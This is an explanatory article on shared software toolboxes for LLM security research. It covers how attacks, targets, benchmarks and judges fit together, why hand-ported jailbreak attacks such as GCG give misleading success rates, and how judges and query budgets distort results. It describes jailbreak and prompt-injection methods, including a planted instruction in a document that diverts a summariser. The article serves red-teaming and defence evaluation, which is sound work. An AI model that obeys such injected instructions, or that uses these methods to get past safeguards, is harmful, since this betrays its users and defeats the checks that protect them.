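# Shared toolboxes for AI security research: the case for and against interchangeable attack, target and benchmark modules

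## Attacks, targets and benchmarks as separate pieces of software

A shared toolbox for AI security research is a software library that packages published attacks, the systems they target and the tests that score them as parts with common interfaces. The aim is to let a researcher run any attack against any system on any test. Several such libraries exist for large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots and AI assistants. According to *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which describes one of these toolboxes, new work still often comes as code that runs only in the setting of its own paper. Researchers disagree about whether that should change.

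The question arises whenever someone has a defence to test. Suppose a team runs an assistant that summarises documents. Occasionally a document contains a hidden instruction to end the summary with an advertisement for a brand of tea. The team has written a filter that scans each document for such instructions before the model reads it. It wants to know how well the filter stops ten published attacks, each of which disguises the instruction differently, and what it must build to find out.

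The team needs a target, the system under test, which here consists of the model, its standing instructions and the filter. In other studies the target is a bare model, or an agent with its tools. The filter is the defence, a term for anything added to a model to resist attack, including detectors and special training. The team has to run the target with and without the filter, because a low success rate is weak evidence that the filter works if the attacks also fail against the unprotected assistant. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) reports results this way, giving the success of two attacks under each of two defences and the drop from the undefended model.

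A benchmark supplies the test cases and the rules for scoring them. In this example, the test cases are a fixed set of documents and the instruction to plant in each. A judge applies the rules. It may be a few lines of code that search the summary for the name of the tea, or a second language model that reads the summary and gives a verdict. Both make mistakes. The text search would count a summary that warns the user about the advertisement as a success for the attacker. Robey checked six automatic judges against the majority vote of three expert annotators on 100 prompts and responses, and counted each judge's false alarms and missed successes separately.

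The harness is the code that runs the attack on each case, passes the target's response to the judge and records the verdict. The attack success rate (ASR), calculated from these records, is the share of cases in which the judge marks the attack as successful. If 30 of 100 summaries end with the advertisement, the ASR is 30%. The team must also measure utility, meaning how well the assistant still summarises ordinary documents, because a filter that blocked every document would reduce the ASR to zero but leave users with no summaries. For chat models, a common check is whether they refuse harmless requests, and the toolbox in *AdversariaLLM* includes 250 safe prompts for this purpose.

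Interpreting any of these numbers requires the threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. The tea seller wants an advertisement in the summary, can edit one document but not the user's request, and may or may not know that the filter exists. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out a taxonomy of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to the OECD, it sorts attacks in much the same way, by the attacker's goals, capabilities and access, and knowledge of how the system learns.

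### Kinds of attack

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its makers trained it to refuse. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that the attacker is typically the user, who controls the model's input directly.

Prompt injection hides instructions in material a model reads, to divert it from its user's task. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), it works because an LLM receives instructions and data in one stream of text with no enforced boundary between them, so only learned habits determine which it follows. A single planted document can reach any number of users, a warning that *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) traces to early work by Greshake and colleagues.

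People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injections. Willison (2024), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", complained that others kept using it for jailbreaking. The categories overlap because a jailbreak is defined by the attacker's goal and an injection by how the attack works. *SoK* (2026) makes this distinction and concludes that neither category contains the other. The tea advertisement is an injection but not a jailbreak, since nobody trained the model to refuse to mention tea.

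White-box access lets the attacker see the target's internals, including its parameters, while black-box access allows only sending inputs and reading outputs. The type of access limits which attacks a team can run. Robey could test GCG on only two models, Vicuna and Llama-2, because the attack needs white-box access to use a model's gradients (measures of how its output would shift with small changes to the input).

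A static attack is the same for every defence, such as a fixed set of ten disguises tried on every filter. An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted for the particular defence under test, for instance by studying the team's filter to find what it lets through. Automated searches have features of both, since their procedure stays fixed but the text they produce depends on the target's replies.

### The contract

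If the team downloaded ten repositories, each might load its own model, read its own test cases and call its own judge. The team would then have to extract each attack and connect it to the summariser. An attack module avoids this work because its author has already fitted it to a contract, which is the set of inputs, outputs and settings that every module of one kind must share. With contracts, the team can write its experiment in a few lines of code and change only the attack's name between runs.

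```
target    = load_target("summariser", defence="our_filter")
benchmark = load_benchmark("hidden_instructions")
judge     = load_judge("instruction_followed")

for name in ["attack_01", "attack_02", ..., "attack_10"]:
    attack = load_attack(name, max_queries=20)
    result = run(attack, target, benchmark, judge)
    print(name, result.asr)
```

The function `run` is the harness. A second, shorter loop over clean documents would measure utility. Behind the code stand four contracts, which for the summariser might look like this:

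| Module | Goes in | Comes out | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | a test case and access to the target | a document carrying the instruction, with a log of queries | query limit, random seed |
| Target | the user's request and a document | a summary | model version, defence on or off |
| Benchmark | its name | test cases and scoring rules | which subset to use |
| Judge | the test case and the summary | success or failure | judging model, threshold |

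Separating the parts saves more work as their number grows. Ten attacks, three targets and two benchmarks make 60 combinations. Connecting each combination by hand may take 60 small jobs, while fitting each part to its contract takes 15, plus the harness. This assumes that the parts are compatible, and much of the design work in a toolbox goes into deciding what counts as compatible.

Existing contracts for attacks are quite small. In the *AdversariaLLM* toolbox, an attack takes a settings object and has one method, `run`. The method receives a model, a tokenizer (the component that splits text into the units a model processes) and a dataset, and returns a result in a standard format. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also requires a single entry point, and a declared list of parameters and their defaults. Its judge takes the query and the response and returns true or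 false. It keeps the harness's scoring out of the attack module so that one judge can score every attack by the same rule.

*MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark for jailbreaks over several turns of conversation, divides attacks into smaller parts. Each attack must have one component that writes the next prompt, another that decides whether the attack has met its goal, and a third that chooses the next action, such as retrying a failed turn. Researchers can then replace one component and keep the rest, but packaging an attack takes more work if its inventors didn't separate these steps.

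Contracts also determine what a toolbox can test. Fang and colleagues give defences two hooks, one for the prompt before the model sees it and one for the response afterwards, and a filter like the team's could use the first. At its release, *AdversariaLLM*'s toolbox was designed for defences built into the model and did not yet directly support add-ons, so the team would have to write extra code to make its filter run as part of a model. If the target's contract exposes only text, white-box attacks cannot run. The tea example cannot be expressed if the attack's contract allows it to write only the user's message, because the attacker in that example writes in a document.

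Choosing settings is harder, because attacks differ widely in how much time and computation they use. Robey found that PAIR, a method in which one LLM repeatedly revises prompts aimed at another, needed on average 34 seconds and about three cents' worth of queries to find a successful jailbreak, while GCG required specialised hardware and tended to run far longer. A harness can give both attacks the same budget or run each with the default settings from its own paper. Fang and colleagues used the defaults in their main comparison, reasoning that a common budget might change how a method was meant to operate. The resulting success rates compare attacks that used unequal amounts of computation, so they also plotted success against the number of tokens (units of text) that each attack consumed.

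### The image-classifier libraries, 2016 to 2019

Interchangeable attacks are older than LLM security. Researchers on image classifiers began collecting methods for making adversarial examples, which are images with barely noticeable changes that cause a classifier to mislabel them, in software libraries. CleverHans appeared in 2016, and the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) gives two uses for it: developing more robust models and providing standardised benchmarks. The report argues that results from different implementations are not comparable, because a good score might reflect either a robust model or a weak version of the attack. In *Foolbox*, Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017) complained that the code for most known attacks was either unavailable or tied to one machine-learning framework, and that versions of the same attack differed in many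 details. In *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018), most of them at IBM, addressed the library, known as ART, to researchers benchmarking new attacks or defences on a large scale and to developers building secure applications. ART's interfaces already distinguished between levels of attacker access. A black-box attack could be run against any classifier that returned predictions, but a white-box attack needed a further interface that returned gradients. In *advertorch v0.1*, Ding, Wang and Jin (2019) listed their library's aims as simple and consistent interfaces, concise reference code and fast execution.

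Rauber and colleagues also gave a mathematical reason for collecting many attacks. They defined a model's robustness as R = ⟨ρ(x)⟩, the average over inputs x of ρ(x), where ρ(x) is the size of the smallest change that makes the model err on x. Finding that change exactly is close to impossible in practice, but any successful attack gives an upper bound on ρ(x), so the best available estimate is the smallest change that any of the attacks finds. Adding an attack can lower this estimate but never raise it. As Rauber and colleagues warned, the estimate may still be far too high if every attack in the collection fails. Goodfellow (2018), who had helped to write CleverHans, made a similarly limited claim for it in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, saying that benchmarking with it would show that a model was robust "to the best known attacks". Ding and colleagues dealt with one cause of such failures.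 Some defences process an image in a way that leaves gradient-based attacks without a usable gradient, so advertorch included a wrapper that substitutes the gradient of another function for that step. The researcher has to choose the substitute, so even this early library left part of the attack to be fitted by hand to the defence.

Researchers disagree about LLM toolboxes for much the same reasons. Fang and colleagues, like others who favour shared modules, want new attacks in a common format soon after publication, because integrating them by hand takes weeks or months and leaves test suites out of date. Other researchers argue that a packaged attack gives little evidence about a defence the attack's author never saw, and that a serious test needs an attack fitted to that defence. Some would keep their purpose-built code because they think a shared framework takes more work to learn, maintain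 and check than it saves.

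## What goes wrong when an attack is re-implemented by hand

Suppose the team starts with GCG, the first of its ten attacks. GCG appends a string of tokens to a request and uses the model's gradients over many steps to find versions of the string that make a compliant reply more likely. GCG was designed to jailbreak chat models, but the team wants to run it against the summariser. The summariser runs on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, so the team has the white-box access GCG needs. Porting means making an attack written for one target run correctly against another. A port's fidelity is how closely it matches the published attack in method and result.

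A team that re-implements an attack by hand has to read the paper, find the settings it leaves out, replace the message format, connect the new target, match the query budget, choose a judge and compare the result with the published figure. A mistake at any of these steps can change the attack success rate (ASR) without crashing the program or producing an error message.

### Reading the paper and finding the missing settings

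A published success rate applies to one model, one set of test cases and one way of counting successes, and the paper may not identify all three. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a review of pitfalls in LLM security research, found that more than 20% of the papers it examined were ambiguous about which model they had used. Its case study showed that resistance to jailbreaks changed with the model's snapshot (its dated release) and with quantization, which stores a model's parameters at lower precision to save memory. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux et al., 2025) lists studies that used only 40, 50, 100 or 159 prompts, and notes that many papers explain their selection poorly or not at all. Some papers score one answer per test case, while others record a success if any of many answers passes. A team that mistakes the second kind of rate for the first will check its re-implementation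 against the wrong figure.

The paper's algorithm also leaves choices to whoever writes the code. Beyer and colleagues measured the effect of some of these choices by running GCG against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in six set-ups. They regarded each set-up as a best effort that a researcher might make.

| Message template | Token filter | Precision | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face default | strict | 16-bit | 85% |
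| Meta's recommendation | from nanoGCG | 16-bit | 78% |
| Meta's recommendation | strict | 16-bit | 77% |
| Meta's recommendation | non-ASCII characters allowed | 16-bit | 73% |
| Meta's recommendation | strict | 8-bit | 71% |
| No system message | strict | 16-bit | 47% |

The message template is the text that software wraps around each message before the model receives it. The system message contains the model's standing instructions. The token filter discards candidate strings that an attacker could not send. nanoGCG is a widely used implementation of the attack. Hugging Face is a company that hosts open models and supplies software to run them.

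Every row uses the same attack and model, yet the ASR ranges from 47% to 85%. Even among the set-ups with a system message, it varies by 14 percentage points. A team that got 71% could not tell from that number whether the model resisted the attack or the 8-bit version had changed the outcome.

### Replacing the message format

A chat model's template adds control tokens to the user's text to mark where each turn begins and ends and who is speaking. These tokens differ between model families, so GCG code written for Vicuna needs a new template before it can attack Llama 3.1. If a team gets the template wrong, the model still replies, because it can continue almost any sequence of tokens.

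Ready-made software does not remove the risk. *AdversariaLLM* reports that some implementations on Hugging Face used templates that differed from the model makers' defaults. Others had wrong or incomplete end-of-turn tokens, or incorrect length limits that caused long inputs to be trimmed inconsistently. Some templates insert the current date, so the same test can send the model different text on different days. The paper's toolbox saves the full sequence of tokens the model received at every step, so researchers can find such differences afterwards.

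Whitespace errors are harder to spot. GCG searches for a string that makes the model begin its reply with particular words, which the code stores as a list of tokens. Some models normally produce a whitespace token before the first word. If the list omits that token, the search must find a string that also suppresses it, which is much harder. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama-2-7B with and without this error, and reported that it could reduce the ASR by 28%. A person reading the replies would probably miss the error, because the software often drops the whitespace when it turns tokens back into text. Beyer and colleagues advise developers to compare the model's output with the intended sequence token by token.

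### Connecting the new target

GCG's original code places its adversarial string after the user's request, but the tea seller can write only in the document, which is elsewhere in the model's input. If the team leaves the string after the request, it will measure the success rate for the wrong threat model.

Moving the string creates a second problem, which is that the text may be tokenized differently. A tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary and tends to merge adjacent characters into longer tokens when the vocabulary contains them, so the result can depend on whether the software tokenizes the text in pieces or as a whole. As a simplified example, suppose the vocabulary contains "sum", "mary" and "summary", the existing text ends in "sum", and the attack's string begins with "mary". Tokenizing the two pieces separately keeps "sum" and "mary" apart, while tokenizing the joined text can merge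 them into "summary".

```
split in two pieces:   [sum] [mary]
split as a whole:      [summary]
```

GCG works on tokens, not text, so its code can place the token `[mary]` directly after `[sum]` and measure the model's response. An attacker who sends text cannot reproduce that input outside the test code, because the target's tokenizer will encode the combined string as `[summary]`, and the model may respond quite differently to that.

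Earlier implementations tried to filter out such candidates by converting the attack's tokens to text, splitting the text into tokens again and checking that the same tokens came back. In the example, "mary" passes this check because the tokenizer returns `[mary]` for the string alone. The check leaves out the surrounding text, so it misses the merge at the boundary. The *AdversariaLLM* toolbox instead splits the whole conversation, including the template, and rejects a candidate if any part of the token sequence changes.

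*AdversariaLLM* compared the two filters on 3,000 GCG runs (750,000 candidates). Its own filter rejected 56.4% of the candidates and nanoGCG's rejected 54.7%, a difference of 1.7 percentage points that the paper describes as 2% more invalid sequences. The extra rejections affected 94% of runs, which is plausible because 1.7% of the 250 candidates in each run is about four. If *AdversariaLLM*'s filter also rejects everything nanoGCG's does, then about 4% of the candidates that nanoGCG's filter accepted were invalid. In some cases the share was as high as 15%.

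This error makes an attack look stronger than it is, because the test may count a success that no attacker could obtain by sending text. The whitespace error makes the attack look weaker, so a port with both errors may produce a believable ASR because they offset each other.

*AdversariaLLM* reports that its corrections, which also cover whitespace and end-of-turn tokens, together raised the ASR by up to 28% on some models. The supporting experiment ran GCG against Llama-2-7B on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, excluding its copyright cases. It counted a case as a success if the string from any step so far had worked. The paper does not specify whether 28% means percentage points or a relative increase. An ASR of 50% would rise to 78% if it means percentage points and to 64% if it means a relative increase. Percentage points seem more likely, since the same group described the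 difference between 85% and 77% in the table above as 8%. The group's earlier experiment with the same attack and model also attributed 28% to whitespace alone, so whitespace may account for most of the gain.

The way the harness runs the model can also change the answers. To save time, a harness usually sends prompts to the model in batches. The software pads the shorter prompts, which in principle should not affect the replies. The toolbox's developers tested this with greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses its most probable next token, so random sampling could not explain any differences. With the usual code, only 19% of Llama 3.1 8B's batched outputs matched its outputs when it processed each prompt alone. With the toolbox's code, 71% matched over 256 tokens.

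The size of this improvement is uncertain. In a second comparison, the developers counted how many tokens matched before the outputs diverged. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average rose from 7.5 to about 53, but it would have been above 180 if 71% of outputs had matched for all 256 tokens. The new code did better on five of the six models and worse on Phi-3-mini, where the average fell from 54.5 tokens to about 46. Both comparisons still indicate that ordinary batching often changes Llama 3.1 8B's answers. The judge may then give a different verdict, so an attack string that works alone may fail in a batch.

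### Matching the query budget

An attack that gets more attempts will usually succeed more often. If each attempt has an independent probability *p* of success, the probability of at least one success in *K* attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^K

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that if each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 90 attempts raise the chance of at least one success to about 60%, even though the attack itself has not improved. A team must therefore give its port the same budget as the original, but whether the budgets match depends on what the team counts.

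With its default settings, GCG makes 256,000 forward passes, each of which runs the model once on an input, and 500 backward passes, which calculate gradients. It then takes a single answer from the target. PAIR takes up to 60 answers from the target and 60 from the model that revises its prompts. At 500 tokens per answer, Beyer and colleagues put this at 60,000 forward passes, plus the computation needed for judging. A limit of 60 answers from the target would therefore not restrict GCG, but a limit of 60,000 forward passes would stop it less than a quarter of the way through its search.

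The two measures correspond to different attackers, so neither can replace the other. A service that blocks a user after 20 suspicious requests limits how many answers an attacker can get. An attacker who has a copy of the model can search privately for as long as the computing budget lasts. Elapsed time matters to both, but it depends on the hardware and how well the code is written, so a time limit could cut a slow port's search short. The *AdversariaLLM* toolbox records queries, elapsed time and the number of arithmetic operations for every attack. It also separates the resources used to find an attack string from those used to sample answers to it. GCG uses nearly all its resources on the search, while Best-of-N, which tries many versions of a prompt with small random changes, uses nearly all of them on sampling.

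Someone who ports an attack can misread its query limit, because people count queries differently. The *AdversariaLLM* toolbox counts each forward pass as a query, whereas people who test commercial services often count one request and its answer. A limit of 1,000 queries could therefore allow 1,000 full answers or only two answers of 500 tokens each.

Nguyen and colleagues showed that changing the budget can reverse a comparison between attacks. On Vicuna, an attack that rewrites the request reached an ASR of 64% when it could run five searches of up to five rounds each. DeepInception, which sets the request in a fictional scene, reached 32% with one answer per request. When Nguyen and colleagues gave DeepInception five answers and limited rewriting to one search of up to five rounds, DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%. The number of answers and the number of searches changed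 at the same time, so the experiment can't separate their effects, and rewriting still used extra model calls to revise and check its prompts. They tested 50 requests and did not repeat the full experiment, but a reversal this large is a good reason to report results at several budgets.

They also tried giving a model more attempts without any attack. Llama 2 7B answered each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, with the wording unchanged and the default sampling settings of Ollama, a program for running open models. When Llama 2 answered each request once, a judge based on another language model found no successes. With 100 answers per request, the judge found at least one success for half the requests. If a port allows 100 attempts, the team should also give the unmodified request 100 attempts. Otherwise, the team will credit the attack with gains that came from repetition.

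### Choosing a judge

The team may save every answer correctly and still have to choose between very different success rates. In an invented example, it runs the port on 100 documents and gets 100 summaries:

| What the summary contains | Number | Judge A: searches for the tea's name | Judge B: checks for an advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of the tea | 55 | failure | failure |
| A warning about the planted instruction that names the tea | 20 | success | failure |
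| The tea's name in a garbled sentence | 7 | success | failure |
| The advertisement, as instructed | 18 | success | success |
| **ASR** | | **45%** | **18%** |

If the original paper's judge counts many more responses as successful attacks than the team's judge does, a re-implemented attack will look much weaker than the published one, even if it is a perfect copy.

Real differences can be larger. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, against three models. Its ASR was 96.0% when the judge only checked that common refusal phrases were absent, 62.7% with a trained classifier, and 2.7% with a language model that followed detailed scoring instructions. The researchers inspected 50 of Vicuna's answers and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English, which the phrase search could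 count as successes because they contained no refusal.

A small coding error can have a similar effect. The scoring instructions in that study come from StrongREJECT, a published judging method. The judge decides whether an answer is a refusal (*r* = 1) or not (*r* = 0), and rates how specific (*s*) and convincing (*c*) it is from 1 to 5. The final score is

z = (1 − r)(s + c − 2) / 8

which runs from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as a success. Nguyen and colleagues report that an earlier thesis on their experiments omitted the rescaling step from its equation. If a team coded the plain average of *s* and *c* and kept the 0.5 threshold, every answer except a refusal would pass, because the average of two ratings between 1 and 5 cannot fall below 1.

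LLM-QC's *JudgeZoo*, a companion package to the *AdversariaLLM* toolbox, is meant to prevent mistakes of this kind. It includes 13 published judges, some of which are models trained for judging and others prompts that turn a general model into a judge. It uses each judge's original code where possible and converts every verdict to a harm score between 0 and 1. It also warns users who run a judge on a different model from the one in the original paper. The package works without the rest of the toolbox. Its developers thought judging was more likely to become standardized than attacks, since few researchers had adopted earlier attack frameworks.

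A common interface still leaves decisions to the team. One judge in the package, AegisGuard, has a permissive and a defensive version, so the name alone does not identify the scoring rule. Many of the others can assess only one request and one answer, so for longer conversations the package by default gives them the first user message and the final reply. If an attack begins with an innocent question and reaches the harmful request several turns later, the judge would compare the final reply with the wrong request. Researchers also disagree about what counts as success in long conversations. *MT-JailBench* rescored several multi-turn attacks by requiring three judges to agree, and the ASR fell most for two attacks whose own judges had been more permissive.

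Using the same judge everywhere does not guarantee a fair comparison. Let α be the true success rate, T the share of real successes that the judge recognises and F the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes. The expected ASR is then

E(ASR) = αT + (1 − α)F

T and F can differ between targets, for example because one model's writing style confuses the judge. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives a worked example in which two systems have the same true success rate but expected ASRs of 46% and 60%. The team's filter could cause this problem. If it removes part of a document, the style of the summaries may change, and the judge may be more or less accurate on them than on the unprotected assistant's summaries.

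Correctly packaged attacks do not solve the problem either. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used the *AdversariaLLM* toolbox's implementations to attack four models, and human annotators then checked 6,642 answers that an automatic judge had marked as harmful. Only 1,437, about 22%, were harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers.) The annotators used a fairly generous standard, counting an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked. Four other judges performed only slightly better than chance on average. The study labelled only answers that the first judge had flagged, so it is good evidence of false alarms but little evidence of how many real successes judges miss.

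More attempts also produce more false alarms. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, an attack that samples 90 answers has about a 60% chance of recording a success even if none of them is harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that such errors had an especially large effect on the success rates of Best-of-N, which could make up to 10,000 attempts per request in that study.

Changing the judging model is only part of the fix. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six judging methods and found that their agreement with human labels differed widely even when they used the same underlying model. If the team changes the judge, it should score the same saved answers with the old and new methods and have people check a sample, especially where the two disagree.

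### Checking against the published figure

The team can test its port by running it on the original paper's model and comparing the two success rates. This catches large errors but can miss moderate ones when the sample is small. Beyer and colleagues give the example of an attack that succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, which is an ASR of 50% with a 95% confidence interval of 41.7% to 58.3%. If the published figure were 57%, the team could not tell whether the seven-point gap came from a coding error or from chance. Matching rates are also weak evidence that the port is correct, because errors that raise the ASR may offset errors that lower it.

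Matching the published result on the original model also doesn't test any changes the team makes afterwards. The summariser has a different template, attack position and filter, and there is no published figure for it. The team can reduce the risk by reproducing the old result first, then changing one part at a time and saving the exact tokens and answers at each stage. If the original code is available, the team can run it alongside the port and look for the first step where the two differ.

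### When libraries re-implement the same attack

Research on image classifiers shows what can happen once such ports become part of a shared library. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks, taken from the attacks' authors and from six libraries, including CleverHans, Foolbox and ART. To compare implementations on equal terms, it wrapped each target in code that counted forward and backward passes, stopped each attack at 2,000 passes and kept the best altered image found by then.

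They measured more than the share of images on which an attack succeeded, since an attack can fool almost any classifier if it may change an image enough. Like Rauber and colleagues, they looked for the smallest change. For each attack, Cinà and colleagues plotted the classifier's accuracy against the permitted size of the change. They also plotted a curve for the best result that any attack had found on each image. Their optimality score is

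optimality = (cε₀ − A) / (cε₀ − A*)

where *c* is the classifier's accuracy on unaltered images, ε₀ is the size of change at which the best combined result reduces accuracy to zero, *A* is the area under the attack's curve up to that point and *A\** is the area under the best curve. An attack that always matches the best result scores 1, or 100%, and one that never fools the classifier within that range scores 0.

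In one test on small images from CIFAR-10, APGD, one of the strongest attacks in the comparison, scored 90.9% with the original code but about 26% with ART's version. Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to a default setting that made ART restart the search from five random points, while the original used one. The extra restarts used up the budget of 2,000 passes before the attack could look for smaller changes, so ART's version might do better with more computation. The ASR of ART's version, which allowed changes of any size, was still 98.8%, so a user who looked only at that number would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

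The original code was not always the strongest version of an attack. On larger images from ImageNet, the original APGD scored 36.2% and 39.1% under two ways of measuring the size of a change, while the version in another library, AdvLib, scored 95.9% and 97.0%. The two versions used different loss functions by default, so they measured the attack's progress differently. A faithful copy of the original would have kept the weaker default. Toolbox developers therefore need to tell users whether they aim to reproduce the published attack or to provide the strongest version of it.

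Cinà and colleagues also found coding errors that made attacks crash, such as one in Foolbox's version of an attack called FMN. Crashes are easier to deal with because the user knows that something has failed, whereas a different default still produces a complete set of results. *Evaluating the Evaluators*, by Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, says that public libraries often contain rewritten attacks that nobody has validated against the original code.

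A shared contract does not prevent this. In Trebiani, Cinà and colleagues' *AttackBenchLib*, a newer package based on the benchmark, every attack takes a model, images, labels and optional targets, and returns altered images with pixel values between 0 and 1. This lets the harness run implementations from different libraries in the same way. But the contract does not specify the number of restarts or the loss function, so both versions of APGD could satisfy it while differing greatly in strength. The benchmark detects the difference only because it runs many implementations on the same classifiers and compares their results.

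The team has no such comparison for its summariser. Suppose its port succeeds on 60 of 100 documents without the filter and on 9 with it. The filter may have stopped most of the attacks. Or it may have reformatted each document and changed the tokens around the attack's string, which the port prepared for the original text. An attacker who allowed for the new format would then still succeed. The harness reports an ASR of 9% in both cases, so a weak port can make the defence look strong with no sign of an error. The control run without the filter would not reveal the problem, because the port works there. Researchers would probably investigate if their own new attack scored only 9%, but they may be less suspicious when their own defence produces the same result.

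## The case for interchangeable modules

If a team ports an attack badly, its filter can look stronger than it is, and every other team that ports the attack by hand runs the same risk. Advocates of shared toolboxes want someone to port each attack once, check it carefully and publish it as a module. They argue that this saves repeated work, makes results from different papers comparable and exposes weak defences sooner.

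### How the work grows

The earlier example, in which 15 adapters replaced 60 separate jobs, follows a general rule. Connecting *a* attacks, *t* targets and *b* benchmarks by hand takes *a* × *t* × *b* jobs, while a toolbox needs only *a* + *t* + *b* adapters, each of which fits one part to its contract. With 30 attacks, 10 targets and 2 benchmarks, the difference is large:

```
by hand:        30 × 10 × 2 = 600 jobs
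with adapters:  30 + 10 + 2 =  42 jobs
```

The gap widens as the collection grows. Adding a 31st attack takes one more adapter, or 20 more integration jobs if researchers connect it by hand to every target and benchmark. The figure of 600 jobs is an upper limit because researchers can usually reuse some of the code from one target for the next, and few groups want every combination.

Adapters don't remove the need to check that each combination behaves correctly. GCG's tokenization errors, for example, depend on the attack's string, the model's tokenizer and the surrounding text, so a module that works on Vicuna can still go wrong on Llama 3.1. Let *w* be the hours needed to write one connection or one adapter, and *v* the hours needed to check one combination. The total work is then

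by hand: atb(w + v)

with modules: (a + t + b)w + atb·v

Suppose *w* is four hours and *v* is one. The 600 combinations take 3,000 hours by hand and 768 with modules, a saving of 74%. Checking accounts for 600 of the 768 hours, because each module needs only one adapter but every combination must still be checked. If each check took four hours instead of one, modules would save less than half of the work.

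In practice, researchers check a sample of attack-model pairings. For each of the 30 attacks in Jailbreak Foundry, Fang and colleagues compared the success rate on one model with the published rate. They then ran all 30 attacks on 10 models, so at least 270 of the 300 pairings were not checked this way.

### What a shared library saved

Jailbreak Foundry also measures how much less code the modules need. For 22 of its attacks, the inventors had published working code, in 19 separate codebases that contained 22,714 lines in total. The corresponding modules contain 9,549 lines, 58% fewer. They also rely on a shared core of 2,014 lines, which handles tasks like sending requests to different model providers, retrying failed requests and recording costs.

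Each codebase shrank by 693 lines on average, so about three attacks save enough code to offset the core's 2,014 lines. Counting the core lowers the overall reduction from 58% to 49%. Offsetting all the shared code may take somewhat more attacks, because the core's line count apparently excludes the dataset loaders and judges, which belong to a separate component.

Fang and colleagues examined a few attacks more closely to see which code had disappeared. The table separates each attack's own method from its whole codebase.

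| Attack | Whole codebase | Whole module | Method in the original | Method in the module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 536 lines | 101 lines | 18 lines | 18 lines |
| ReNeLLM | 2,081 lines | 390 lines | 218 lines | 202 lines |

Nearly all the savings came from code around the methods, such as evaluation scripts, logging and dataset handling. Each group had written this code for itself, and advocates want to eliminate that repeated work. The methods themselves hardly changed, so a shared library saves little on an attack whose code is mostly method. Two modules grew, and one of them, for an attack called TrojFill, is 1.84 times as long as the original.

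Fang and colleagues also report, in their slides for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), a "mean reused-code ratio" of 82.5%. This figure is easy to misread. For a module of *m* lines, the ratio is

reuse share = 2,014 / (2,014 + m)

The reuse share is 95% for the short DeepInception module and 59% for the longest module, which has 1,385 lines. The 82.5% figure is the average over 26 modules, so it counts the whole core 26 times. The modules total 11,881 lines, and if the core is counted once, it makes up only 14.5% of the library. The reuse share does describe the situation of someone adding an attack, who can rely on 2,014 existing lines and write about 460 new ones. But it doesn't measure how much code the library saves, because adding useless lines to the core would raise it.

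The reduction may also have causes other than sharing. AI coding agents rewrote every attack, and they may have written more compactly than the original researchers or left out experiments and options that the module didn't need. A fairer test would have the same agents rewrite the same attacks as standalone programs and compare the lengths. Even then, line counts would be only a rough guide to the hours of work saved.

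### Comparable results

The second argument is that published attack success rates (ASRs) are hard to compare. Fang and colleagues give the example of QueryAttack, whose paper reports an ASR of 82.2% for GPT-4 on the AdvBench set of harmful requests, and Past-Tense, whose paper reports 88.0% for GPT-4o on another set, JailbreakBench. Because the models, request sets and procedures all differ, a reader can't tell from the two numbers which attack is stronger. Running the inventors' own code wouldn't settle it either, because each repository has its own prompts, scoring and log format.

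With all the attacks in one library, Fang and colleagues could run them under the same conditions. They tested 30 attacks on 10 models, with requests from AdvBench and GPT-4o as the judge. The results for three of the models show how much an average can hide:

| Model | Average ASR | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 78.8% | 50% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.5% | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9.13% | 0% | 82% |

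Six attacks never succeeded against GPT-5.1, but another succeeded 94% of the time. Half of the 30 attacks never succeeded against GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and only five succeeded at least 20% of the time. One of those five, Mousetrap, succeeded 82% of the time.

A small set of attacks could easily miss such a weakness. If a team tested GPT-OSS-120B with five of the 30 attacks, chosen at random, it would have an 83% chance of leaving out Mousetrap and a 37% chance of leaving out all five attacks that reached 20%. In the second case, the model would look safe against everything the team tried. With ten attacks, these chances fall to 67% and 11%. This is a good reason to want many attacks in a common format, even if most are weak against any particular model.

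A grid can also mislead if it counts closely related attacks separately. Fang and colleagues compared attacks that try many independent variants of a prompt with attacks that revise a prompt after seeing the model's replies. Revising did better on GPT-4, at 71.5% against 45.0%, but worse on GPT-5.1, at 26.8% against 50.9%. This reversal depends on one method, because two of the five independent-variant attacks were versions of the same attack, and they scored 94% and 90% on GPT-5.1. The other three must have averaged about 23.5%, slightly less than the attacks that revised their prompts.

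Newer models have appeared since these tests, so the figures are better evidence of how uneven a model's resistance can be than of how safe current models are.

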